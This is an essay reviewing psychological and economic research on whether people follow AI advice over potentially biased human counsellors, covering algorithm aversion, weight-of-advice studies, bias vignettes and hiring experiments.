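# Whether people will defer to a less biased AI counsellor over a biased human counsellor

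## What deference to an adviser means, and how people treat machine advice in general

A counsellor here means any person or system that advises someone on a decision about their own life, such as which courses to take, which job to apply for or what to do about a marriage. School counsellors, doctors, careers advisers and therapists all do this, and since the early 2020s many people have also asked AI systems for such advice. Human counsellors can be biased, giving different advice to people who differ only in sex, race or class. An AI system may be more or less biased than a human counsellor, depending on the system, so its bias has to be measured. The question is whether people will follow an AI system's advice when it is less biased. Psychologists have studied for decades how people treat machine advice in general, and their findings are a starting point.

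### Trusting, choosing and following

In a hypothetical case, a sixteen-year-old student is choosing her maths course for next year. Her school counsellor, who has known her for two years, recommends the standard course. The school's AI system uses the same grades and recommends the advanced one. Among students with these grades, the counsellor sends boys to the advanced course more often than girls, but the AI system does not.

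We can ask which adviser she trusts, which she consults, and whose advice she follows. Her trust is how fair or competent she would rate each adviser on a questionnaire. Her choice is whether she books the counsellor or opens the laptop when she has half an hour for only one of them. Whose advice she follows depends on what she puts on the form when it is due. She may think the AI system fairer, go to the counsellor anyway because he knows her, and then follow the AI system's advice and sign up for the advanced course. We therefore learn only a little about the other two from an experiment that measures one.

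Deference means acting on an adviser's recommendation instead of one's own judgement or another adviser's. Often a professional receives a machine's recommendation and decides whether to apply it to the person it concerns. Researchers call it an override when the professional departs from the recommendation, as when the counsellor sees the AI system's recommendation of a different course but still enrols the student in the standard one. More deference is not always better, because people may follow a machine's output without enough checking and so adopt its errors. This is called automation bias, and a much-discussed test of it involves child-protection staff who were given faulty risk scores.

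Bias in an adviser is error in a consistent direction, especially giving different advice to people who differ only in group membership. Noise is error that varies unpredictably from case to case, as when a counsellor is stricter on Mondays. A less biased adviser is not necessarily more accurate, because noise also adds to total error. For example, a counsellor might put every girl's chance of passing an advanced course five points too low, while an AI system misses by twenty points, too high as often as too low. The AI system would have no bias against girls, but nearly every girl would still get a better forecast from the counsellor.

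To measure how far people follow advice, psychologists mostly use a simple procedure. A participant makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the student first estimates her chance of passing the advanced course at 60%. The AI system estimates it at 80%, and she revises her estimate to 70%. Her weight of advice is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean that she adopted the AI system's estimate.

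The measure detects small shifts that a yes-or-no choice would miss, but it requires numerical answers, and most life decisions are yes-or-no choices. A student who moves from 60% to 70% sure has given the advice half the weight, but she will still take the standard course if she wanted to be at least 75% sure.

When two people are about equally good at guessing, each would usually do best to average their own guess with the other's, which is a weight of 0.5. People tend to give advice less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools the results of earlier studies, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. Since people hold on to their own first guess whoever the adviser is, an experiment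 in which they partly discount a machine's advice doesn't by itself show that they treat machines differently.

### What happens after the machine makes a mistake

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human judges with statistical formulas, and the formulas did better. Later reviews found the same, but people still preferred human judges. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed in *Algorithm Aversion* that this is because people are quicker to abandon a machine than a human after the same mistake. The "algorithm" in their five experiments was a statistical model, a formula fitted to past data. It did not converse or explain itself, so it had little in common with a chatbot.

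In the first experiment, 361 participants acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read the files of real past applicants, which included test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each one's percentile rank in the class. The model made its own forecasts from the same information. Dietvorst and his co-authors randomly split the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true outcome after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own, also with feedback. A third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. All participants then moved on to ten more forecasts, which earned them a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose beforehand whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

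People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat their own forecasts. This cost them money, because the model was clearly better. Its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the true outcomes, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and betting on it would have earned them $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and the model did better for 610 of them, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

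The pattern held in a second task, which was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. There the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. (In the smaller of the two airline experiments the effect was not statistically significant among those who had actually seen the model win; in the larger one, with 1,036 people, it was.)

The confidence ratings partly explain why people reject the better forecaster. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made bigger errors. People also expected far too much of the model. In the large airline experiment, participants with no experience of either forecaster expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They were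 similarly overoptimistic about themselves, expecting about 17 and getting about 2, but that disappointment reduced confidence much less.

The last of the five experiments is the most useful for counselling because participants' pride in their own forecasts could not affect their choice. Its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, much as the student chooses between two advisers. As in the earlier experiments, seeing the model err made people less willing to choose it. Participants seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than earlier participants had been to bet on it over themselves, but this compares two separate experiments, and Dietvorst and colleagues advise caution.

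Participants also answered a side question about whether the human or the model was better at various parts of the job. On a five-point scale where 3 meant a tie and 5 meant that the human was much better, participants gave 3.60 and 3.48 for "treating each student individually" in the two business-school experiments that asked. The figures for treating each state individually were 2.94 and 2.89, a tie or a slight edge to the model. So participants thought humans were better at individual treatment when the cases were people, but not when they were states. They thought the model weighed information more consistently, which is the quality one would want in an adviser who should treat boys and girls alike, but many still turned it down.

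### The same advice with a different author

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran experiments that seemed to show the reverse. In *Algorithm appreciation*, they gave everyone in an experiment the same advice and changed only its stated author. The advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to other people or to an algorithm (averaging is a very simple algorithm). Any difference in the weight of advice therefore had to come from the stated author, not the quality of the advice. People gave the same number more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced it.

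| Task in the experiments of Logg and colleagues | Weight of advice, human adviser | Weight of advice, algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph (202 people) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts (215 people) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive and funny one stranger will find another (286 people) | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with a university sample | 0.35 | 0.50 |

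Before publishing, they showed the matchmaking task to 119 academic researchers and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected participants to favour the human advice by 0.14. Participants actually favoured the machine advice by about the same amount.

When participants had to choose which estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, the figure fell to 66%. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own opinion, which would also make people less likely to follow a human adviser.

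The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and her co-authors point out that in the 2015 experiments, too, people who had seen no track record either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. They also object, fairly, that later writers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, when its finding is about how people respond after seeing one make mistakes.

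Two of their other results are less encouraging. When participants learned that the human advice came from one random person and the algorithm's from the pooled guesses of 314, they gave the algorithm a weight of only 0.34, though by the usual arithmetic of averaging they should have given it nearly full weight. They appreciated the algorithm in the sense that they discounted it less than the person, but they still discounted it heavily. For the other result, 70 people who worked in American national security answered the same forecasting questions as 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The sample was small, 67 of the 70 were men, and they surely differed from the public in more than expertise. But school counsellors are professionals too,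 and this is a reason not to assume that they will respond to an algorithm as lay people do.

### When people think the machine is able but impersonal

By the 2020s, well over a hundred studies had found that people either favour or resist AI. To find out why the results differed, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They sorted 93 kinds of decision by whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task calls for personalisation, meaning attention to what is particular about them. They claim that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable and see no need for personalisation, and otherwise prefer a human.

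Consistent with this, the pooled average effect was d = 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held, and d = −0.50, in favour of humans, everywhere else. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly drawn rating of the human is higher than a randomly drawn rating of the AI about 64 times in 100.

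These two conditions explain most of the results in the two founding papers. People who have just watched a model make repeated errors think it less capable, so the first condition fails. Guessing a man's weight from a photograph doesn't require a personal touch, and people assume that algorithms are good with numbers, so both conditions hold. The matchmaking result fits less well. Predicting whether Julia will enjoy dinner with a particular man sounds like a very personal task, yet participants still gave the algorithm more weight. Perhaps it matters that Julia was a stranger and that the participants wouldn't be at the dinner themselves.

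Counselling is most likely a task for which people may accept that an AI is capable but still want to be treated as individuals. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) places therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis in this group, because people feel that a human is better able to recognise their circumstances. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate estimates for such tasks, where negative values indicate aversion to AI. They range from −0.36 to −0.43, depending on how the tasks are classified and which studies are excluded. The estimate with the most data is based on only 56 results and 4,902 people. Its 80% prediction interval, the range in which four out of five new studies should fall, runs from −0.88 to 0.15. A new experiment on counselling could therefore find strong aversion or none and still be consistent with the framework.

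The supplement also has evidence on the common guess that people turn away from machines when feelings are involved. Thirteen coders rated how emotional each kind of decision was. Among emotional decisions for which people thought AI capable, the average was 0.18, which leans towards AI but is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The need for individual treatment predicted aversion better than emotion did. This suggests that a student choosing a maths course may be reluctant to take an AI system's advice, because the choice is personal to her even though it is not especially emotional.

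There are two reasons to be cautious about the framework. First, it compares results across studies, and studies that differ in personalisation also differ in other ways. Second, its newest studies appeared in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Participants were judging hiring software, robots, medical algorithms and statistical forecasts, and people may not find a system that remembers their earlier messages as impersonal as these.

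Aversion to AI does seem to be weakening. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades, reports a mild average aversion of −0.21. The aversion shrinks towards zero in the most recent years and is smaller in more realistic studies. However, the change is strongest for judgements of performance and competence, which is only one of the two conditions that Lu and his co-authors think necessary. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) also pooled 468 results from customers of firms that use AI agents, and found that customers on average still respond less favourably to these agents.

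### Rating advice and having to act on it

Another meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, by Jin, Yang, Freling and colleagues, focuses on the difference between people who must act on advice, like the student, and people who only evaluate it, like someone reading about her. Participants who had to accept or reject a recommendation preferred human advice, while those who evaluated what a human or an AI had produced as bystanders showed no significant preference.

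*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a paper, uses the example of a health plan. People rate a plan from an AI as highly as one from a human if they don't have to act on it, but they are more likely to adopt a plan if a human recommended it. The summary attributes this preference to empathy and trust. The preference weakens when the decision is psychologically distant, for instance because it has little to do with the person making it.

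This seems to conflict with *Algorithm appreciation*, whose participants did act on the advice, with money at stake. But they were judging a stranger's weight or how well a pop song would do. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, an article about that paper, also suggests that the two literatures might diverge because work on algorithm aversion has concentrated on decisions for oneself, while decisions for other people feel more distant. This would also account for Julia and her dinner. Consistent with this, Lu and his co-authors report that appreciation of AI was more pronounced when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.

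### What to expect in a counselling office

Together, the two meta-analyses suggest fairly clearly that the student will lean towards the counsellor, even if she believes the AI system is the better judge of who will pass advanced maths, because the advice is about her and she has to live with the result. Her preference should be about 0.4 standard deviations if the average carries over. Her classmates, who have nothing at stake, may well rate the two recommendations equally. If so, a school that tested its new system by asking people to rate sample advice would overestimate how many students will follow it.

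The 2015 result about visible mistakes is harder to apply to counselling, because students seldom find out that the advice they got was wrong. A student who takes the standard course never learns how she would have done in the advanced one. This helps both advisers keep students' trust, and it probably helps the AI system more, since people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error. It doesn't help when anyone can see the error, such as a recommendation for a course that the school does not offer.

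Design changes can also reduce algorithm aversion somewhat. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce it and found a modest average benefit of 0.23, rising to 0.55 for changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting counsellors adjust an AI system's recommendations may therefore increase uptake, but they can also use those adjustments to reintroduce their own bias.

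These experiments did not test biased human advisers. The human forecasters of 2015 were inaccurate, and the human advisers of 2019 gave exactly the same advice as the algorithm, but neither group treated some people worse than others. This might matter a good deal. People seem to want a human counsellor because they expect a human to see them as individuals, and a counsellor who responds partly to a student's sex fails to do that. If the student knew, her main reason for preferring him would be weaker. But this kind of bias shows up only when many students with the same grades are compared. She sees only her own recommendation, and a counsellor who remembers her name may still seem to treat her as an individual.

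## Experiments that tell people the human may be biased

A student can't tell from a single recommendation that her counsellor treats girls differently. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling people that the human is biased, or might be, and then asking whether they would prefer a machine. Most of these experiments involve people who make decisions about others, such as recruiters or loan officers, whereas a counsellor gives advice that the student can ignore. They are still the most direct test of whether knowing about human bias makes people more likely to prefer a machine.

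### Jobs, loans and university places

In three experiments published in 2022, business-school researchers asked people recruited online who should make decisions about them when jobs, loans or university places are scarce. The AI was an imaginary computer program that participants knew only from a short description.

In the first experiment, 119 people imagined applying to two companies, one where an experienced HR manager would judge their application and one where an AI program would. They moved a slider to show which would be more impartial, from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI. The average was 4.18, about 0.8 standard deviations towards the AI. Yet 76.7% preferred the HR manager. Participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job (d = 0.58), which probably explains much of this preference. One participant pointed out that a machine wouldn't take their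 charm into account. Of those who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it was less biased.

The second experiment mentioned bias explicitly. Its 369 participants considered decisions about whether they would get a job, keep a job, get into university or get a loan. For each decision, they chose between a human who favoured people with certain characteristics and a program that ignored demographic characteristics. The researchers varied whether the participant had the favoured characteristics. 63% of participants chose the human when the bias was in their favour, 19% when it was against them and 37% when they didn't know which way it would go. The direction of the bias accounted for about 22% of the differences between participants, and its effect was much the same in all four decisions.

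So people choose the machine when they know that the human is biased against them. However, participants were asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job, loan or place. The 63% who chose a human biased in their favour may have been trying to improve their chances, and may not have thought the human fair.

In the third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager applying for a new job. Half read that people in their industry respected them, and half that people looked down on them. They then chose whether a human or an AI would interview them and make the hiring decision. In the respected group, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% in the other group, so most people who expected to be looked down on still wanted the human. In another experiment, where the researchers told participants that the human was biased against them, 81% chose the AI. The two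 experiments differed in other ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that participants in the third had to infer the bias, and nobody told them the AI was unbiased. The story also made the low-status group feel less qualified than their competitors, so some of them may have chosen the AI for reasons unrelated to bias, such as expecting rejection by a machine to be less embarrassing.

These results apply only partly to counselling. A bias in your favour clearly helps you when someone is handing out jobs, but it is less clear that it helps when someone is giving advice, because a boy whose counsellor overrates him may end up in a course he fails. He might still enjoy being overrated and keep going to the counsellor for that reason.

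### A choice with money at stake

Participants in those experiments had nothing to lose by their choice. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022 working paper; journal article 2024), the choice affected people's pay. The researchers recruited 362 people, average age 25, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The researchers then paired these people and showed them what each had earned. A third party, either a human or an algorithm, would redistribute the tokens between the two, and in the main sessions participants could say which they wanted.

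The researchers surveyed 506 people on what a fair redistribution would be, and the algorithm picked among their answers at random, choosing the more popular ones more often. The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to be fair.

To make bias possible, the researchers used an old method from social psychology and first asked everyone to choose between a painting by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky. In some sessions, both members of a pair and the human who might decide for them learned each other's choices, so the human could favour someone who had chosen the same painter. Earlier research had shown that people can discriminate even between groups as trivial as these.

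Participants chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time when nobody knew about the paintings and 63.89% when everybody did. The direction of the possible bias made no difference either. Participants chose the algorithm 64.6% of the time when the bias would have hurt them and 63.4% when it would have helped them.

This differs from the 2022 experiments in two ways, and I think the overall preference for the algorithm is the easier to explain.

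The human saw only how many tokens each person had earned, so they couldn't take charm into account and had little chance to treat people as individuals. This gave people less reason to want a human, as Lu and his co-authors would predict. Participants also knew that the algorithm applied several hundred people's ideas of fairness, which may have made it more appealing.

The finding that possible bias had no effect on the choice is harder to apply elsewhere, because few people expect to lose money for liking Kandinsky, and the human gained nothing by discriminating. A student who suspects that her counsellor underrates girls has a much better reason to worry. The possibility of bias did seem to affect how participants felt about the result. Those who knew about the paintings were about 0.3 points less satisfied with the eventual decision on a seven-point scale, and rated it less fair by a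 similar amount, though the evidence for the fairness rating is weaker.

Participants also liked the humans' decisions better once they saw them. When Chugunova and Luhan compared ratings by the same person, human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both fairness and satisfaction. The algorithm treated each type of token separately, so 12% of its decisions followed no single principle of fairness, against 5% of the humans'. For example, it might redistribute what someone had earned by skill but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything. Participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points less fair, though they readily accepted decisions based on a consistent principle they didn't share. The preference for human decisions remained after the researchers controlled for this inconsistency. An AI system that recommended advanced maths but basic physics to a student with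 equal marks in both would probably annoy her in the same way, even if it treated boys and girls impartially.

### Thinking about one before judging the other

People may also come to view AI more favourably without learning anything new about human bias. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they would be to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the decision, and how likely if human recruiters did. The researchers randomised the order of the two questions.

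People who had first thought about human recruiters were less worried about AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. People who had first thought about AI were more worried about human recruiters, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. The comparison therefore favoured AI in both orders, which is what we would expect if people already assume, like the participants in the 2022 experiments, that computers are more impartial.

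Neither account gives the size of these shifts. With 11,000 respondents, even a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so the shifts could be very small. The study measured worry, and people can worry less about AI and still want a human to interview them.

Stoeckel warns that the effect doesn't depend on the AI being fair. Someone who wants the public to accept an AI system could talk about the failings of human recruiters without showing that the system is any better. The same concern applies to medicine. Researchers at Lehigh and Seattle universities found that patients who had been thinking about human bias saw AI as potentially fairer, according to Medical Economics (2024). A hospital could promote a diagnostic system by reminding patients of human bias, whether or not the system is good.

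### Letting a biased human consult the machine

A school can use both a counsellor and an AI system by having the counsellor consult the system before he advises the student. Wang and Dietvorst tested opinions of this kind of arrangement in three preregistered studies with 2,411 participants, reported in the poster *Neither Biased Algorithms nor Biased Humans are Desirable*. They told participants that the human, the AI, both or neither were biased, and asked whether the human should consult the AI. The first study was about doctors making diagnoses, the second about judges passing sentence, and the third about grading essays for a prize. The third also gave participants an incentive to choose carefully.

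| Who is biased | Doctors: opposition to consulting AI (1–6) | Judges: opposition to consulting AI (1–6) | Essay grading: share choosing AI consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.91 | 4.10 | 55% |
| Human only | 2.36 | 2.69 | 73% |
| AI only | 3.93 | 4.83 | 44% |
| Both | 3.16 | 3.28 | 49% |

On the six-point scale, a score below 3.5 means people lean towards consulting the AI. Participants were mildly against letting an unbiased judge consult an unbiased AI, but clearly in favour once they learned the judge was biased. Across the study of judges, human bias reduced opposition by 0.74 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for doctors, at 0.33, perhaps because people were already fairly happy for doctors to use AI.

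People's answers were odder when both the human and the AI were biased. They leaned slightly towards letting the doctor or judge consult the AI, and split almost evenly over the essays. Consulting the AI makes sense if the two biases are in opposite directions, but if both are against women, the AI will only make the human more confident in his mistake.

The first two studies also make up a University of Chicago thesis, *Neither Biased Algorithms nor Biased Humans are Desirable* (2023). The work does not seem to have appeared in a journal, so it deserves somewhat less weight than its sample size suggests. Its results fit the second of the 2022 experiments, where people also wanted the machine once they knew the human was biased. Consultation is a weaker remedy, though, because a biased counsellor can still override the AI.

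### Whether people notice bias when they see it

All this assumes that somebody tells people about the bias or at least makes them think of it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, instead let people see it for themselves. Their 179 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at ten loan applicants, five men and five women. For each applicant, participants saw a prediction of whether the person would repay, guessed whether it was right, and then learned what had happened. About half the participants believed the predictions came from a credit analyst, and the rest believed they came from a statistical model.

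Eight of the ten applicants had repaid their loans, but four of these eight had received a prediction that they wouldn't. In the unbiased version, the four were two men and two women. In the biased version, they were the four women who had repaid, and the predictions for the men were all correct. A real counsellor's bias would rarely be this obvious.

Participants judged the model more harshly than the analyst for identical predictions. They rated it as less fair (d = −0.33) and were less willing to have their own bank use it (d = −0.53). There was no significant difference until participants saw the first mistake. This resembles the 2015 result that people lose confidence in a machine more readily than in a human, but here the model and the analyst made the same mistakes.

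The gap was also larger when the mistakes were biased. After the first biased mistake, the model's fairness rating fell further than the analyst's (d = −0.43), while after the first unbiased mistake there was no significant difference. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because seeing one woman wrongly turned down is little evidence of a pattern. The final ratings are more informative because participants had seen all ten cases by then, and they rated the biased analyst about as highly as the unbiased model.

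The written comments suggest why. Among the 78 comments that the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. One person noticed that the model had never predicted that a woman would repay, whatever her job or credit history. Two people who had watched the analyst turn down every creditworthy woman called the analyst fair. The sample is small and combines the biased and unbiased versions, but it suggests that people can overlook even blatant bias when they think it comes from a human.

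If so, the student might not recognise the counsellor's bias even if she saw her classmates' recommendations. She might attribute the pattern to the counsellor's judgement of each person, yet suspect an AI system of sexism if it produced the same list.

### Being told and finding out

The main objection to the experiments that favour the machine is that their vignettes state the human counsellor's bias as a fact, which participants have no reason to doubt. People don't learn about their own counsellor's bias this way. The second of the 2022 experiments also guaranteed that the program was impartial, which no school could honestly promise without testing its system.

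Personal experience gives much weaker evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the student thinks it equally likely that her counsellor is fair or biased. If he is fair, he recommends the standard course to 40% of students with her grades. If he is biased, he recommends it to 50% of the girls and 30% of the boys. He recommends it to her. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is biased is now

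(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.56

so her suspicion rises only from 50% to 56%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size by the usual statistical standard, the school would need records for about 90 boys and 90 girls with the same grades. It may have these, but she doesn't.

In practice, she would have to hear about the bias from someone else. She might not believe them, particularly if they were selling the AI system. She might also accept that counsellors in general underrate girls but make an exception for the one who has known her for two years. The experiments used strangers, so they can't measure how strong this loyalty is.

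Some evidence suggests that telling people about bias can change what they do as well as what they say. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. But these warnings were about a machine, and the Toronto results suggest that people are readier to think badly of a machine than of a human, so a warning about a human counsellor might have less effect.

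The vignettes are worth taking seriously even though their participants had nothing at stake. Participants in the essay-grading study did have an incentive, and learning of the human's bias still raised support for consulting an unbiased AI by 18 percentage points. In Hamburg, where people could also gain or lose money, the paintings made no difference. Whether people are told about the bias or left to work it out seems to matter more than whether they have something at stake. A school that published its counsellors' recommendations for boys and girls with the same grades would come fairly close to telling people about the bias.

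Even then, the student wouldn't have to switch to the AI system. If she knows that her counsellor puts every girl's chance of passing five points too low, she can add five points to his estimate and keep going to him. To do this, she needs to know the size of the bias as well as its direction. If she hears only that he is biased against girls, she can't tell how much to add, and following the AI system becomes the simpler way to correct for the bias.

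## People who expect bias against their own group

A woman who has worked in software for ten years, or a patient whose doctors have dismissed her symptoms, may already expect worse treatment than other people get, without an experimenter telling her that a human may be biased. If human bias drives people towards machines, people like these should be among the first to choose a machine.

Most of the evidence about people who expect bias against their own group comes from hiring, where people are assessed rather than advised. An applicant who loses a job because of a recruiter's bias can do little about it, whereas a student can ignore a biased counsellor's recommendation or correct for the bias. An applicant also wants a high score more than an accurate one, while a student choosing a maths course has more reason to want the truth. Both differences make a biased human worse as an assessor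 than as an adviser. So if women don't turn to a machine even when applying for jobs, we shouldn't expect many students to do so when they want advice.

### When the human assessor is a man

In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) ran three online experiments with 1,107 Americans, expecting women to choose an algorithm more often when the human alternative was a man. The participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm, which never ran.

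The first experiment involved 76 women and 42 men who were unemployed and looking for work. After filling in a form about their age, education, last industry and time unemployed, they chose whether an algorithm or a research assistant would assess their chance of finding work within six months. They would win 50 cents if the assessor rated their chance higher than another participant's. Among the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the assistant was a man, and 39% did when the assistant was a woman.

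In the second experiment, participants imagined applying for their dream job. The figures for women were 46% and 25%. In the third, participants imagined applying for a new role at their own company and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Women averaged 3.52 when the HR manager was a man and 3.02 when the manager was a woman.

Women favoured the algorithm more when the human assessor was a man, but in the second and third experiments most of them still favoured the human. Even with their dream job at stake, 54% chose the man. The unemployed women were the exception, perhaps because their human assessor would see only a short form and couldn't treat them as individuals anyway.

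The evidence is also weaker than three positive results suggest. The second experiment at first found no significant difference among women (44% against 31%), and Pethig and Kroenung then recruited another 200 participants. They disclose this, but adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. The third result was barely significant (p = 0.0498).

Men also shifted towards the algorithm when the human assessor was of the other sex. Their shifts were smaller than women's and not statistically significant, but the paper's regression estimates imply that the difference between the sexes could be due to chance in all three experiments. In the third experiment, both men and women tended to think the algorithm was more objective than a human of the other sex but less objective than a human of their own. Some of what looks like women's fear of sexism may therefore be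 a mild preference for being judged by someone like themselves.

### A real vacancy for a web developer

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) describe an experiment, begun in November 2021, in which they advertised a real web developer job on American job sites. They received CVs from 726 people, 76% of them men, and invited every applicant to a written online interview with five questions, such as what motivates them to achieve results. Each invitation said, at random, that either AI software or a hiring team would evaluate the answers. The interview was otherwise the same, and the researchers recorded who finished it.

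When they expected a hiring team, 52% of the women and 60% of the men finished, compared with about 69% of the women and 48% of the men when they expected AI. The gap went from nine points in favour of men to about 22 points in favour of women.

However, nearly half of this change came from men dropping out. Avery and colleagues suggest that some men may have counted on charming a human recruiter. The increase among women is also less certain. Once the researchers controlled for training, experience and race, it fell from 18 points to 15 and was no longer significant at the 5% level, although the difference between the sexes remained clear. Women made up 22% of those who finished under the hiring team and 29% under AI, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

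The invitation didn't claim that the AI was fair, so applicants relied on what they already believed. To learn what that was, the researchers surveyed 129 other tech workers. The women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI, while the men expected about the same from both. But among the women who finished the interview, those assessed by the hiring team worried about bias no more than those assessed by AI. This could be because the women most worried about the hiring team had already given up, but the evidence is only indirect, since nobody asked the women who gave up.

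The same pattern appeared by race in an unplanned analysis. Applicants from racial minorities finished more often when they expected AI, and white applicants finished less often. The rise was largest among minority women, and the fall was largest among white men.

### Recruiters who saw the machine's scores

Avery and colleagues then asked 507 people who worked in tech, most with hiring experience, to rate the finished applications. Each rated two men and two women from 0 to 100, knowing that the ratings would help decide who got the job. Some saw the applicants' first names, some saw no names, and some saw the first names and the AI software's scores. The last group shows whether decision-makers will change their minds because of an AI's scores.

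Recruiters who saw only the names rated women 2.9 points lower than men on average, or 0.15 standard deviations. When they saw no names, the gap disappeared, so they had probably been reacting to the applicants' sex. When they saw both names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer significant.

The difference between a gap of 2.9 and one of 1.1 could be due to chance (p = 0.22), so it doesn't show that the AI scores removed the bias. The evidence is better at the top of the range, which matters most because employers hire from there. At the 90th percentile of ratings, the scores moved the gap by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02).

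The software's scores were low, averaging 31, and seeing them brought the recruiters' average down from 73 to 56. But the recruiters didn't simply copy the software, since only 8% of their ratings were within five points of its scores. The scores had the most effect on recruiters who believed that men are better at web development. These recruiters rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the scores and 0.6 points lower with them. Some of the tendency to rate women lower may have remained, since recruiters were still more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his.

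The software's vendor, which the paper doesn't name, markets it to recruiters as unbiased but doesn't disclose how it avoids bias. In this experiment, the software's scores averaged 30 for men and 32 for women, which is reassuring. But nobody tested how well the applicants could build websites, so the similar averages don't prove that equally skilled men and women got the same score.

The paper's most striking claim is that AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. This is an estimate, based on combined data from the two experiments, of what would happen if a firm used AI at both stages. At the 90th percentile, the share of women rose by 7.7 percentage points, from roughly 5% to 12.5%. The claim is correct, but the large majority of applicants near the top were still men.

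### Women who avoided GPT-4o

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found that AI made women less likely to apply. The preregistered experiment had 1,191 participants from the United Kingdom, about half of them women. For the "job", participants added two-digit numbers for a minute, then wrote a short application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done.

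They then decided whether to apply. Those who didn't apply got £4. Those who did got £16 if their application ranked first in a group of four, and nothing otherwise, so applying paid off on average only for people with more than a 25% chance of coming first. Each participant made a separate decision for each of four assessors: a human employer recruited online, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, a human employer advised by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o advised by a human employer.

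| Who assesses the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o only | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Both sexes applied less often when GPT-4o was the only assessor. Involving a human reduced this effect. The fall among women was statistically significant when GPT-4o had the final say and the human only advised, but not when the human had the final say.

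Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI deters women more than men. On average, women were 4.6 points less likely to apply when GPT-4o alone was judging, and men were 3.2 points less likely, but judging by the reported p-values, the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. Attitudes to competition explain more than gender does. Earlier in the experiment, participants had chosen whether to be paid for each correct sum or to compete for a larger payment. Men who chose to compete applied about equally often whoever was judging. Men and women who avoided competition were both about four points less likely to apply to GPT-4o than to a human.

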